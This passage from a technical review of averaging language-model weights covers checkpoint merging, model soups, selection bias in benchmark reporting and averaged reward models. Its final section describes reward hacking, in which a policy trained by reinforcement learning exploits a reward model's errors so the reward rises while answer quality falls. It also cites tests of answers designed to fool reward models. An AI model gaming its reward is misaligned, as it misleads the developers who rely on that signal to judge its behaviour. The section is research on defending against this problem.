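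The best decayed checkpoint scored 62.67 on average and the best merge 63.95, a gain of about 1.3 points. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the two models scored 62.90 and 64.07, so most of the gain survived, although the merged model was slightly worse at code. The improvements in the paper's abstract look larger because they are relative. Its 5.5% improvement on MMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge, is 2.1 points.

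This is a rare test with equal training budgets and a check after fine-tuning, and it favours merging. I still expect the true advantage to be somewhat smaller than reported. The team chose each branch's best checkpoint by its benchmark average, and because it tried several window lengths, merging had more chances to produce a high score. The merged model was also worse at predicting text, with a loss of 0.697 against 0.675. Tian and colleagues read the higher loss and better scores as a sign of better generalization, but choosing checkpoints by benchmark score could also produce this pattern. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because merging still led after fine-tuning, when the tests also covered agent tasks.

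The advantage of merging seems to depend on the data. On the ordinary pre-training mixture, the team compared merges of four checkpoints with full 100-billion-token learning-rate decays at five points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens. The scores were close, and merging had less of an advantage than on the high-quality data. Merging may help more on high-quality data because decaying the learning rate shrinks the model's updates on that data, while a constant rate lets the model learn more from it.

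*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, reached the more modest conclusion that an average of constant-rate checkpoints could match a model whose learning rate had decayed. The paper tested mixture-of-experts models and dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The largest had more than 100 billion weights. As Tian and colleagues point out, the ByteDance team mainly compared merged models with the checkpoints that went into them. A constant-rate checkpoint is noisy and therefore easy to beat, so the size of that gain is little help in deciding whether to give up decay.

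Merging checkpoints is useful even when it only matches the results of learning-rate decay, because developers often want to know halfway through a run how good the finished model would be. Five trial decays of 100 billion tokens each would require training on 500 billion tokens, while merging existing checkpoints requires no extra training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, reports in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it kept an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights during pre-training to estimate early how the model would perform after decay.

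Combining checkpoint averaging with learning-rate decay adds little. Tian and colleagues tried merging checkpoints saved during a decay and, separately, starting a decay from a merged model. Neither beat an ordinary decay, though starting from a merged model gave an early lead that later disappeared. In the *Extra-Merge* experiments, on models of up to 2 billion weights, the plain average similarly had a lower loss than the latest checkpoint while the learning rate was high, but the gap closed as the rate fell.

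### What developers of released models did

Most developers who average for a release have nevertheless lowered the learning rate first. Meta did so for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it brought the learning rate down to zero at the end of pre-training and averaged checkpoints from that annealing phase to make the final base model. Meta did not report how much the averaging added. On Tian and colleagues' evidence it was probably not much, since the decay would already have removed most of the noise. (Meta also averaged models after fine-tuning, which is a separate step.)

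SK Telecom, a South Korean company, did something in between for its 688-billion-weight model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* gives a peak learning rate of 0.00022, which the team lowered in two stages to a tenth of that and then held constant for the rest of pre-training. The six checkpoints in the released average come from the end of this constant period and span only about 8 billion tokens, or 0.1% of pre-training. Ling-mini's windows were at least ten times as long, at a far higher learning rate relative to the peak. Six checkpoints so close together must be nearly identical, so averaging them was safe but probably gained little.

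The A.X K2 team names its weighting after the 1 − √ curve and says it favours recent checkpoints, but by Tian and colleagues' formula, that curve favours older ones. With six checkpoints, the oldest gets about 41% of the average and the newest about 9%. The team either used a different formula under the same name or described the weights the wrong way round. The choice of weighting probably makes little difference for such similar checkpoints.

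The best public evidence on merging after a full decay comes from *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, although the model's developers decided against merging. The paper describes a 30-billion-parameter model whose learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak over 5 trillion tokens and stayed there for another 1.6 trillion. The developers had chosen the last checkpoint of that stretch for release. They then trained for a further 0.3 trillion tokens while the rate fell to zero, and tried 22 merges of checkpoints from different parts of the decay. The best merge was a plain average of 13 checkpoints from the final 0.3 trillion tokens.

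| Measure | Unmerged checkpoint | Best merge |
|---|---|---|
| English loss, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.4390 | 0.4396 |
| German loss, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.3656 | 0.3637 |
| English accuracy | 77.39% | 77.28% |
| German accuracy | 80.10% | 80.34% |

The German results improved slightly and the English ones got slightly worse. The team ranked every candidate on each of the four measures and averaged the ranks. The best merge was well ahead, with an average rank of 3.00 against 9.25 for the unmerged checkpoint. But ranks don't show the size of a difference, and every difference in accuracy here is less than a quarter of a percentage point. The best merge also contains checkpoints with up to 0.3 trillion tokens of extra training, so even the small German gain may not come from averaging. I think the developers were reasonable to keep the unmerged checkpoint, which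 they had also used to start the training on longer texts. They did not carry a merge through the later stages, so it is unknown whether the German gain would have lasted.

### Averaging parallel branches

Checkpoints from one run share whatever that run learned badly. A developer can get more variety by starting several runs from the same checkpoint and averaging the results into a model soup before post-training. Mid-training suits this well because it is short compared with pre-training, so repeating it takes relatively little compute, and because the runs share the same pre-training.

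The non-profit Allen Institute for AI took this approach with OLMo 2, a family of fully open models. It repeated mid-training from one checkpoint with the data in a different order each time, then averaged the final weights. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it used three runs of 50 billion tokens each. It also averaged two mid-training runs for the largest OLMo 3 model. The three OLMo 2 runs together used as much compute as one run of 150 billion tokens, so a fair test compares the averaged model with that longer run, which is much harder to beat than each of the three short ones.

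The same question applies to the most striking gain from a soup of this sort. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) describe a mathematics model with one billion weights. After pre-training, they trained three branches on about 6 billion tokens of their best data, much of it worked reasoning, using different data orders and learning rates. They scored the branches and the plain average of their weights on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, with and without a prompt that makes the model reason first.

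| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 61.8% | 59.2% |
| Branch A | 67.4% | 73.0% |
| Branch B | 66.2% | 74.6% |
| Branch C | 64.0% | 71.6% |
| Average of the three | 68.4% | 80.2% |

The soup beat the best branch by 5.6 points with reasoning, far more than averaging usually adds, and by one point without it. But on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy without reasoning fell from 80.5% before the extra training to 63.5%. Prignano and colleagues suspect that the worked examples in their prompt suited GSM8K poorly and that the soup was more sensitive to the mismatch. They give no GSM8K scores for the separate branches, so the drop could come entirely from the new data rather than from averaging.

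The soup's value remains unsettled because two tests are missing. The team reports no single run with the three branches' combined budget. It also started post-training from the model before the extra training, so it did not test whether the soup's lead would last after fine-tuning. The later stages of Limite's training do use averaging, but on other checkpoints.

Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), from the Ant Group team behind Ling-mini, ran both tests in *Trajectory Soup*. They used a newer model, Ling-3.0-Tiny, which has 7.9 billion weights and uses 1.3 billion of them per token. They had noticed that scores rise quickly during mid-training, then level off and eventually fall, so they proposed splitting the budget across several branches instead of using it all on one long run.

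Each branch starts from the same pre-trained checkpoint and changes part of the training recipe, such as the data order, learning rate, batch size or optimizer. The team drops any branch whose training loss is more than 1% worse than the standard run's. It ranks the checkpoints within each remaining branch by their loss on held-out text, averages the best few, and then averages the results across branches.

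Their analysis assumes a bowl-shaped loss and separates two sources of noise. One is the jitter between checkpoints of the same run, $V_{\text{intra}}$. The other is whatever a run picks up early and keeps, $V_{\text{inter}}$. With $N$ branches, and checkpoints in each that are worth $K_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones, the expected loss above the minimum is

$$B + \frac{V_{\text{intra}}}{N K_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{V_{\text{inter}}}{N},$$

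where $B$ is the shortfall that averaging cannot touch. Suppose the jitter is 1, the lasting part is 0.5 and $K_{\text{eff}}$ is 4. The two noise terms add up to 0.75 for one run and 0.25 for three. More checkpoints from the single run could never bring its total below 0.5. But if three branches have to share one run's budget, each trains for a third as long and $B$ may grow, so the formula alone does not favour branching.

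The results were close. In the table, a budget of 1 means the branches together used as many tokens as the single run, and a budget of 3 means each of three branches used the full 600 billion tokens.

| What the team averaged | Budget | After mid-training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoints of one run | 1 | 68.55 | 61.11 |
| Last checkpoint of each branch | 1 | 68.43 | 61.05 |
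| Best checkpoints of each branch | 1 | 68.72 | 61.39 |
| Last checkpoint of each branch | 3 | 68.67 | 61.23 |
| Best checkpoints of each branch | 3 | 68.96 | 61.52 |

At an equal budget, Trajectory Soup gained 0.17 points over the best average from a single run, and 0.28 points after identical fine-tuning. An ordinary soup of final checkpoints did slightly worse than the single run. On a smaller model with 2 billion weights, the equal-budget gain was 0.09 points. I would not choose branches over one long run for such small gains. The budget also counts only training tokens, not storage, the ranking of checkpoints or the search for a good number of branches, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

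Combining branches makes more sense for a developer who has spare compute and a run that has stopped improving. Tripling the budget raised the gain to 0.41 points, all of which remained after fine-tuning. The best score rose from 68.79 with two branches to 69.08 with five, though each added branch helped less. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the soup did better simply because it had more checkpoints to choose from. They compared twelve checkpoints from one run with six from each of two runs, drawn from equally large pools, and the mixed set scored higher at every point in training. This is good evidence that variety helps, though the mixed set required twice as much training.

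Using the last few checkpoints of each branch instead of the best few lowered the score from 68.96 to 68.35, and more elaborate weights did no better than equal ones. Across ten pairs of branches, those that had moved in less similar directions tended to gain more from being combined, with a correlation of −0.80 between similarity and gain. This agrees with earlier findings on image models, where variety helped as long as the models stayed in the same basin.

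### Attempts to improve on the plain average

An average may sit near the valley floor but behind the newest checkpoint, so *Extra-Merge* pushes it forward. It takes the four most recent averages, finds the direction along which they differ most, and moves the newest average further in that direction in steps. Each step is a tenth of the distance between the last two averages along that direction. The search stops when the result is worse than the average it started from.

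In the GPT-2 and LLaMA-style runs, Extra-Merge kept the loss below that of the latest checkpoint even late in the decay, when the plain average no longer beat it. On Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, the mean score on four reasoning benchmarks was 56.88% for the latest checkpoint, 57.07% for the plain average and 57.47% for Extra-Merge. However, the researchers used that mean score to decide how far to extrapolate, so Extra-Merge was tuned on the same benchmarks used to evaluate it, while the plain average was not. The loss results are better evidence, but they cover only base models, and a developer would want to see the gain after fine-tuning before relying on it.

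*QAM* derives averaging weights that correct for the different updates a real decay would have produced. The correction is exact for a bowl-shaped loss and plain gradient descent. With four checkpoints and a linear decay, the averaging weights are 3/32, 13/32, 13/32 and 3/32 instead of a quarter each. Applied to the checkpoints 8, 4, 2 and 1 from the one-weight example, they give 3.28, the same value the real decay reached.

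Real training doesn't have a simple bowl-shaped loss or use plain gradient descent, so the researchers tested the new weights against Tian and colleagues' weights in practice. They used constant-rate checkpoints from the two public runs, SmolLM3 and the larger OpenEuroLLM Prelude. The new weights were worse in 21 of 36 comparisons for the shortest windows, of about 0.4 trillion tokens, but better in 29 of 36 for the longest, of about 1.5 trillion. Some of the long-window differences exceeded 30 points in mathematics for Prelude, but those arose because the older merge failed to generate answers properly. In a fairer comparison on GSM8K, the researchers gave the older method its best window and curve. The new weights, with a straight-line decay and the two longer windows, still scored 1.6 to 2.1 points higher.

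The theory may not explain the gains. The new weights concentrate on the middle of the window, which reduces the influence of very old checkpoints, and any similar weighting might work as well. A different set of weights with the same centre and spread scored slightly higher on GSM8K for both models. *QAM* includes no comparison with a real decay and no fine-tuning of the merged models, so it cannot show that its weights bring a merge closer to a decayed model or that the gains last through post-training.

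## Averaging supervised and preference-tuned runs

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pre-training, so developers can repeat it with different learning rates, batch sizes and versions of the data when they can't predict which will work best. They end up with perhaps a dozen models that all started from the same pre-trained weights. They can then average the weights of several of these models to make a model soup, instead of using only the best one.

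### Uniform and greedy soups

A uniform soup takes two steps:

1. Fine-tune several models from the same starting weights, each with different hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) or a different random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the data.
2. Take the plain average of all their weights.

One bad model can ruin a uniform soup. A greedy soup tests each model before letting it in:

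1. Set aside a held-out set of examples that neither training nor the final test uses.
2. Score every model on the held-out set and sort the models from best to worst.
3. Start the soup with the best model.
4. Average the next model on the list with those already in the soup, in equal shares, and score the result.
5. Keep the new model if the score is at least as high as the soup's previous score. Otherwise discard it.
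6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 to the end of the list.

Here is an invented run with four models:

| Model | Own score | Score of the soup with it added | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | 80.0 | Start |
| B | 79.6 | 80.7 | Keep |
| C | 79.5 | 80.5 | Discard |
| D | 78.0 | 80.9 | Keep |

The final soup is the average of A, B and D. D is the weakest model but still improves the soup. C is better than D but lowers the score, perhaps because it makes the same mistakes as A and B. C might have helped after D was added, but the procedure tests each model only once.

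This takes seven evaluations, four of single models and three of averages, while testing every possible combination would take 15. With 72 models the numbers are 143 and more than 10²¹. The procedure also needs little memory. If the soup already contains $m$ models with the average $\bar\theta$, adding a model $\theta$ gives

$$\bar\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{m\,\bar\theta + \theta}{m+1},$$

so the developer never has to load more than two sets of weights at once.

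A greedy soup can't score lower than the best single model on the held-out set, because it starts from that model and keeps an added model only if the score doesn't drop. It can still score lower on new data.

### The 2022 experiments

Both recipes come from *Model soups*, a 2022 paper in which Wortsman and colleagues tested them mainly on image classifiers. In their largest set of runs, they fine-tuned the 72 CLIP models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They chose the learning rate, training length, image augmentation and other settings at random, and held out about 2% of the training images to select the models for the greedy soup.

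They also tested the models on five collections that differ from ImageNet's ordinary photographs: newly gathered photographs, artworks and other renditions, sketches, household objects in unusual positions, and photographs chosen because earlier classifiers got them wrong. They used none of the five to choose the soup.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run | 80.38% | 47.83% |
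| Second-best single run | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Uniform soup of all 72 | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble of all 72 | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The greedy soup kept only five models and beat the best single run by 0.65 points on ImageNet and by 2.9 points on the shifted sets. The two best single runs illustrate why averaging helps more on unfamiliar images. They are half a point apart on ImageNet but four points apart on the shifted sets, so a developer who picks one run by its ImageNet score risks choosing one that does worse on other images. The uniform soup did best of all on the shifted sets. The greedy procedure selects models using only ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it may discard some that would have helped on other images.

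The ensembles were more accurate on ImageNet, but on the shifted sets the greedy soup matched the full ensemble and beat the greedy ensemble. Ensembles also improved calibration, but soups did not.

Two larger models gained less because they had less room to improve. Each cell below lists ImageNet accuracy, then mean accuracy on the shifted sets.

| Model | Runs | Best single run | Greedy soup | Greedy ensemble |
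|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G | 58 | 90.72% / 84.38% | 90.94% / 85.02% | 90.93% / 84.33% |
| BASIC-L | 20 | 90.83% / 85.63% | 90.98% / 86.40% | 91.02% / 86.20% |

The ViT-G soup contained 14 of the 58 models and set a new record on ImageNet. Its lead over the best single run was statistically significant on every distribution-shifted test set except the one of household objects. A fourth model, ALIGN, gained half a point from a greedy soup of five of its 12 runs. For ALIGN, the uniform soup also beat the best single run. Wortsman and colleagues saw this only when all the runs were good.

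For ViT-G and BASIC-L, every soup ingredient was itself an average, so averaging within a run can be combined with averaging across runs. The team kept two EMAs of the weights during each run, one with a short memory ($\beta$ = 0.999 for ViT-G) and one with a very long memory ($\beta$ = 0.9999999). The long one generally gave the best single model, but the short one gave better soups.

The results on text were much weaker. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned each of five models, three sizes of T5 and two of BERT, 32 times on each of four classification tasks. The greedy soup beat the best single run in 10 of the 20 cases and tied in the other 10. The uniform soup never beat the best single run, and it sometimes failed completely. On a test of grammatical judgement, for example, T5-large's score fell from 61.7 to 0. The learning rates ranged over a factor of a thousand, so some runs probably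 performed badly or ended with weights far from the others.

Even the ten wins are weak evidence. The scores come from the tasks' validation sets, and if the greedy procedure used the same examples to choose which models to average, it was guaranteed to produce only wins and ties. Some of the sets are also small. On a set of 277 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller BERT model rose from 61.0% to 61.7%, which is two more correct answers. The authors called these experiments preliminary.

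### Llama 3 and Command A

Developers of large language models adopted the method anyway. Meta reports in one sentence of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it averaged models from experiments with different versions of the data or different hyperparameters at the reward-model, SFT and DPO stages. This is good evidence that a leading developer found averaging worth doing at all three stages, but Meta doesn't report how many models it averaged, how it weighted them, or how much averaging helped at any stage.

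Cohere assembled Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model, from specialist models. For the multilingual specialist, it trained several models that differed only in random seed, then averaged their parameters with equal weight. This helped slightly after supervised fine-tuning but not after preference tuning, so Cohere averaged across seeds only at the supervised stage.

A likely reason is that the preference-tuned models were too similar to each other. Cohere's peak learning rate for preference tuning was half the supervised one, and it fell to a tenth of its peak, while the supervised rate fell only to half of its peak. DPO also penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. Runs that barely move will make mostly the same mistakes, so averaging them cancels few errors. Cohere did not test this explanation, and it reports the finding for one specialist, so other preference-tuning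 recipes may behave differently. Meta did average models at the DPO stage, but it trained them with different data and hyperparameters, which should produce more variety than a change of seed.

For its code specialist, Cohere averaged only the best seeds, usually two or three, to reduce the effect of chance in training and in small evaluation sets. It did this after a first round of supervised training on a large mixture of code data and again after a second round on the best data. Cohere found that the averaged model from the first round was a consistently better starting point for further training than a single run. A better starting point matters more to a developer than a slightly higher score straight after averaging, because later stages can erase that gain. Cohere gives no scores for either specialist with and without seed averaging, so "slight" is the only available description of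 the effect's size.

### Controlled tests on language models

The cleanest test of seed averaging is *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, Kumar R and P, 2026). It uses Laya, a small model with 421 million weights that reads a question and chooses one of several described options rather than writing text. Khan, Kumar R and P fine-tuned Laya four times on the same 2,818 examples, changing only the seed, and tested every possible soup of the four runs on 743 new questions.

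| Runs in the soup | Number of soups | Mean accuracy of the single runs | Mean accuracy of the soups | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 92.1% | 92.5% | 0.4 (−0.2 to 0.9) |
| 3 | 4 | 92.1% | 93.0% | 0.8 (0.0 to 1.6) |
| 4 | 1 | 92.1% | 92.5% | 0.3 (−0.6 to 1.3) |

The best single run scored 92.6%, about the same as the soups. Khan and colleagues conclude that a soup of seeds "costs nothing and does not help measurably". That is fair for this recipe, but the gains were clearer in a second one, which rewrote the option names in some training examples to teach the model to rely on the descriptions. Averaging pairs of those runs raised general accuracy by 1.1 points (interval 0.6 to 1.7) and accuracy on questions with misleading names by 1.6 points. A gain of about one point is consistent with all of these results, and 743 questions are too few to measure it well.

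The soups were also more consistent than the single runs. Two runs of the plain recipe gave different answers to 9.5% of the test questions, while a soup of two differed from each of its members on 5.2%. Someone who retrains a model regularly may value this even if accuracy stays the same, because fewer answers would change between versions.

Averaging language models still requires a shared starting point. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), soups of separately pre-trained models scored close to random guessing on benchmarks. Soups of runs that continued training from the same existing model slightly outperformed ensembles.

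Meta has published the most extensive study of soups of large language models. *Souper-Model* (Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a benchmark usually has several categories and that different models are good at different ones. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly, models' scores on the different multi-turn categories have correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with each other, but the correlation between scores on the basic multi-turn category and on real requests from users is only 0.07.

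Their method, Soup Of Category Experts, identifies categories whose scores correlate weakly with those of others and picks the best model in each. It then tries different mixing proportions for these models, in steps of 0.1, and keeps the mixture with the highest mean score over all categories. The tests covered BFCL at two model sizes, MGSM (multilingual school mathematics), and part of ∞Bench (very long texts). The candidates for BFCL and MGSM were public models, while for ∞Bench the team trained five 70-billion-parameter models on variations of one data mixture.

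| Test | Candidates | Mean candidate | Best candidate | Plain average of all | Plain average of chosen models | Chosen models, chosen shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, 70 billion weights | 4 | 67.2% | 78.5% | 68.3% | 78.4% | 80.7% |
| BFCL, 8 billion weights | 5 | 66.2% | 72.4% | 69.8% | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| MGSM | 4 | 41.8% | 50.9% | 47.0% | 47.8% | 51.7% |
| ∞Bench | 5 | 26.7% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 27.9% | 28.0% |

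The plain average of all candidates scored above the candidates' mean in every row but never beat the best candidate, as the bowl-shaped loss predicts for models of unequal quality. Leaving out weak models made a large difference on BFCL, where the weakest excluded 70-billion-parameter model scored 62.3%. But the method does not simply remove the worst models, since it kept CoALM-70B with a weight of 0.2 even though that model scored only 54.5% overall.

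The 70-billion-parameter soup solved 32 of the 380 BFCL tasks that all three of its ingredients had failed. It also solved about 97% of the tasks that each ingredient could solve. By contrast, TIES and DARE, which are more elaborate merging methods, scored about 44% when applied to the three 8-billion-parameter models and failed every multi-turn task.

The ∞Bench row is the most relevant to a developer averaging its own runs. The models in that row came from one team and one data mixture, and four of the five scored within a point of each other. The full method gained 0.6 points over the best run, while a plain average gained nothing.

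Maiti and colleagues also compared about 500 single checkpoints on BFCL with about 100 soups made at random. The checkpoints averaged 49.85%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and the soups averaged 52.75%. Nobody picked these soups for their scores, so the 2.9-point gain is credible. However, testing two random checkpoints and keeping the better one would give a similar gain over the checkpoint mean, about 2.7 points on average if the scores follow a bell curve.

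### Which runs, what shares and how many

Changing only the seed is the safest way to produce models to average, but it gives the least variety. Varying the hyperparameters or data gives more variety but risks including an unsuitable run, as probably happened with BERT and T5. Wortsman and colleagues tried soups of up to five CLIP models that differed only in their seed, and found that CLIP benefited more than a model pre-trained on a smaller, less diverse image collection.

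The choice of which runs to average often depends on how much extra training is needed. A developer who has already searched for good hyperparameters can average the saved runs without more training, while each extra seed of a finished recipe requires another full fine-tuning run.

Averaging runs equally is a sensible default when they differ only in their seed, since there is no reason to expect one seed to be better than another on new data. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds on two collections of language tasks and found that none was consistently better than the others. Runs with different hyperparameters can vary a lot in quality, so some selection is usually necessary. A greedy soup selects runs by either including each one or leaving it out entirely.

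Finer control over the shares has brought only modest benefits. Wortsman and colleagues also trained the shares by gradient descent on the held-out set. One share per CLIP model gave 80.89% on ImageNet, slightly worse than the greedy soup's 81.03%, while a separate share for every layer of every model gave 81.37%. Training the shares requires holding all the models in memory at once, which is impractical for large language models. The larger gains from chosen shares in *Souper-Model* came from models with very different strengths.

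The error formula from earlier gives a rough answer to how many runs to average. If a single run has variance $v$ and two runs have covariance $c$, the variance and covariance terms for $K$ runs add up to

$$c + \frac{v-c}{K}.$$

Averaging $K$ runs removes a fraction $1 - 1/K$ of $v - c$, the only part that averaging can reduce. Two runs remove half of it, three remove two thirds, five remove 80% and ten remove 90%. Cohere's two or three seeds therefore capture at least half of the possible benefit with much less compute than ten would take. A larger pool is still useful if the runs vary in quality, because the selection procedure has more to choose from. Wortsman and colleagues' greedy soups used five of 72 models, five of 12, and 14 of 58.

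### Selection bias

All these methods except the uniform soup involve choosing candidates by score, and the highest score among many candidates is usually partly due to luck. Suppose a developer has 20 models that would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and tests them on 1,000 questions. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.45 points. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be almost 1.9 standard deviations, or about 2.7 points, too high, so the developer would report nearly 73% for a model that is no better than the others.

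| Equally good candidates | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates and is smaller when their errors are correlated, as they are when similar models take the same test. For example, a batch of hard questions lowers every score without changing the ranking. If each pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Two soups that contain nearly the same models will have much more similar scores than two separate runs.

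Real runs also differ in true accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with only the seed changed and found that training variation was about twice as large as the sampling error usually quoted for a 1,000-question benchmark. Suppose, in the example above, that the models' true accuracies also vary around 70%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The best score among 20 is then expected to be about 6 points above the average. About 5 of those points would remain on fresh questions because the top-scoring model is better than average. Its score is therefore only about 1 point too high as an estimate of its own accuracy, but about 6 points too high as an estimate of what the recipe will produce next time. A developer comparing two recipes should therefore compare averages over several seeds, not the best run of each.

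Developers can avoid this bias by choosing the model on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. The chosen model's luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the second score is unbiased. This works only if the second set isn't used to make any choices. A developer who sees a disappointing score, changes the soup and tests again on the same questions is now selecting on them too.

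Wortsman and colleagues followed this rule on ImageNet. They chose the greedy soup on held-out training images, then measured it on the standard test images and the shifted sets. They also gave single ViT-G runs an unfair advantage by picking the best run for each test set using its score on that set. This raised the single-run score from 90.72% to 90.78% on ImageNet and from 84.38% to 84.68% on the shifted sets, but the soup still scored higher on both.

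Maiti and colleagues could not follow it in the same way, because their benchmarks have no separate validation and test questions. They chose both the models and the shares using the scores they then reported, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Three models with shares in steps of a tenth give 36 possible mixtures, plus the equal one. The last column of their results therefore reports the best of 37 closely related soups, and some of its lead over the plain average must be luck.

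To check for overfitting, they tested the BFCL soups on common-sense reasoning, instruction following and a set of hard reasoning tasks. The soups scored at most about one point below the best ingredient. This suggests that the soups kept their other abilities, but it doesn't show whether the gain on BFCL would hold for new function-calling tasks. They could have tested this by splitting the BFCL questions at random, choosing the mixture on one half and scoring it on the other.

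Selection bias can also make a soup look worse than it is. In the test on Laya, the best of the four single runs scored 92.6% and the soup of all four scored 92.5%. The single run was picked for having the highest score on those questions, while the soup was the only one made from all four runs, so its score involved no selection. On new questions, the single run's score would probably drop a little and the soup's would stay about the same.

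## Averaging reward models

Errors matter more in a reward model than in a model that only answers questions, because reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers and so tends to find the ones that the reward model scores too highly. Developers average reward models because separately trained ones make partly different mistakes, and averaging should make a mistake that only one of them makes harder for the policy to exploit.

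### From preference pairs to reward hacking

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model after supervised fine-tuning. The developer replaces the final layer, which gave a probability for every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number: the reward $r(x, y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. It then trains on preference pairs, with $y^+$ as the preferred answer to a prompt and $y^-$ as the other. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two rewards into a probability that $y^+$ is the better one:

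$$P(y^+ \text{ is better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}} .$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the better answer scores 2 and the worse one 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training therefore raises the better answer's score relative to the worse one's. But a preference label doesn't record the reason for the preference, so if the better answers in the data are usually longer, rewarding length also lowers the loss.

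As reinforcement learning changes the policy, its answers become less like those in the preference pairs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) points out that the reward model then has to score text unlike its training data. The reward model overrates some of these answers and underrates others, but the optimizer reinforces the overrated ones. This leads to reward hacking, in which the answers improve at first, then get worse while the reward keeps rising.

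A reward model with a small training error can still produce a poor policy under distribution shift, according to a theoretical result cited in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The labels used to train reward models are also unreliable. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, note that tired or confused labellers judge answers by their length, bullet points or politeness, and that the labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

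Recent reward models are still easy to fool. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one sound and one designed to exploit a reward model. On average, the models scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. On one kind of attack, called hedge stripping, one model did so in only 21% of pairs, much worse than guessing.

### The WARM procedure

One defence against over-optimization is to score every answer with an ensemble of reward models and train the policy on the mean or lowest score. This takes more computing than using a single reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is the first study of this approach for language models. With PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, cautious ways of combining the scores eliminated over-optimization when the KL penalty was also well chosen.

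Weight Averaged Reward Models (WARM), from Google DeepMind, needs only one model during reinforcement learning:

1. Fine-tune a language model on example answers and save several checkpoints along the way.
2. Add a scoring layer and train it alone, so that every reward model can start with the same one.
3. Train several reward models on the same preference pairs. Give each run a different data order and slightly different settings for the learning rate and for dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step.
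4. Start some of these runs from earlier supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoints, for more variety.
5. Take the plain average of the runs' final weights.

The shared scoring layer matters because new layers that start from different values can make averaging fail. Ramé and colleagues also kept the settings within a narrow range, with three learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001 and dropout of 5% or 10%. The SFT checkpoints came from steps 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 of one run, since much earlier ones would have made the reward models less accurate.

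They also tried averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run, which requires less training, but this worked less well. Early checkpoints were less accurate, and late ones were too similar to each other for averaging to help much.

### Tests on summarization

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on summaries of Reddit posts, using small models from Google's PaLM family. A much larger PaLM model, rather than people, labelled the preference pairs. The summaries in the training pairs came from versions of GPT-3. To imitate the shift that reinforcement learning causes, they tested the reward models on 92,000 pairs of summaries written by other PaLM models, some of which had already been through reinforcement learning.

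On these pairs, averaging two reward models raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, and an ensemble of the same two did about as well. The methods differed more clearly when the team flipped 25% of the training labels, marking the worse summary as the better one. To fit a flipped label, a reward model generally has to memorize something specific to that pair of summaries.

| Pairs used for the comparison | Averaged model compared with the ensemble |
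|---|---|
| Training pairs with flipped labels | Reproduced the wrong label less often |
| Training pairs with correct labels | Slightly less accurate |
| New pairs of the same kind | Similar or slightly more accurate |
| New pairs from other models | More accurate |

The averaged model had memorized less and generalized better. Its lead on the summaries from other models was at most about two percentage points, though Ramé and colleagues call it "far better" on them.

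The differences were much larger after reinforcement learning. The team trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on the 92,000 pairs, and averaged the best two, the best six or all ten. They tracked each policy during training with a larger control reward model that wasn't used to train it. With a single reward model, the control score rose and then collapsed. Averaging two reward models raised the scores and delayed the collapse, and averaging six had a larger effect on both. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the last four models were less accurate.

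In the most quoted result, a policy trained for 3,500 steps with the average of six reward models beat one trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. The large PaLM model preferred the first policy's summaries 79.4% of the time. Averaged reward models also helped without reinforcement learning, when the team used them only to pick the best of up to 1,000 summaries from an unchanged policy. The chosen summaries beat randomly picked ones up to 92.5% of the time.

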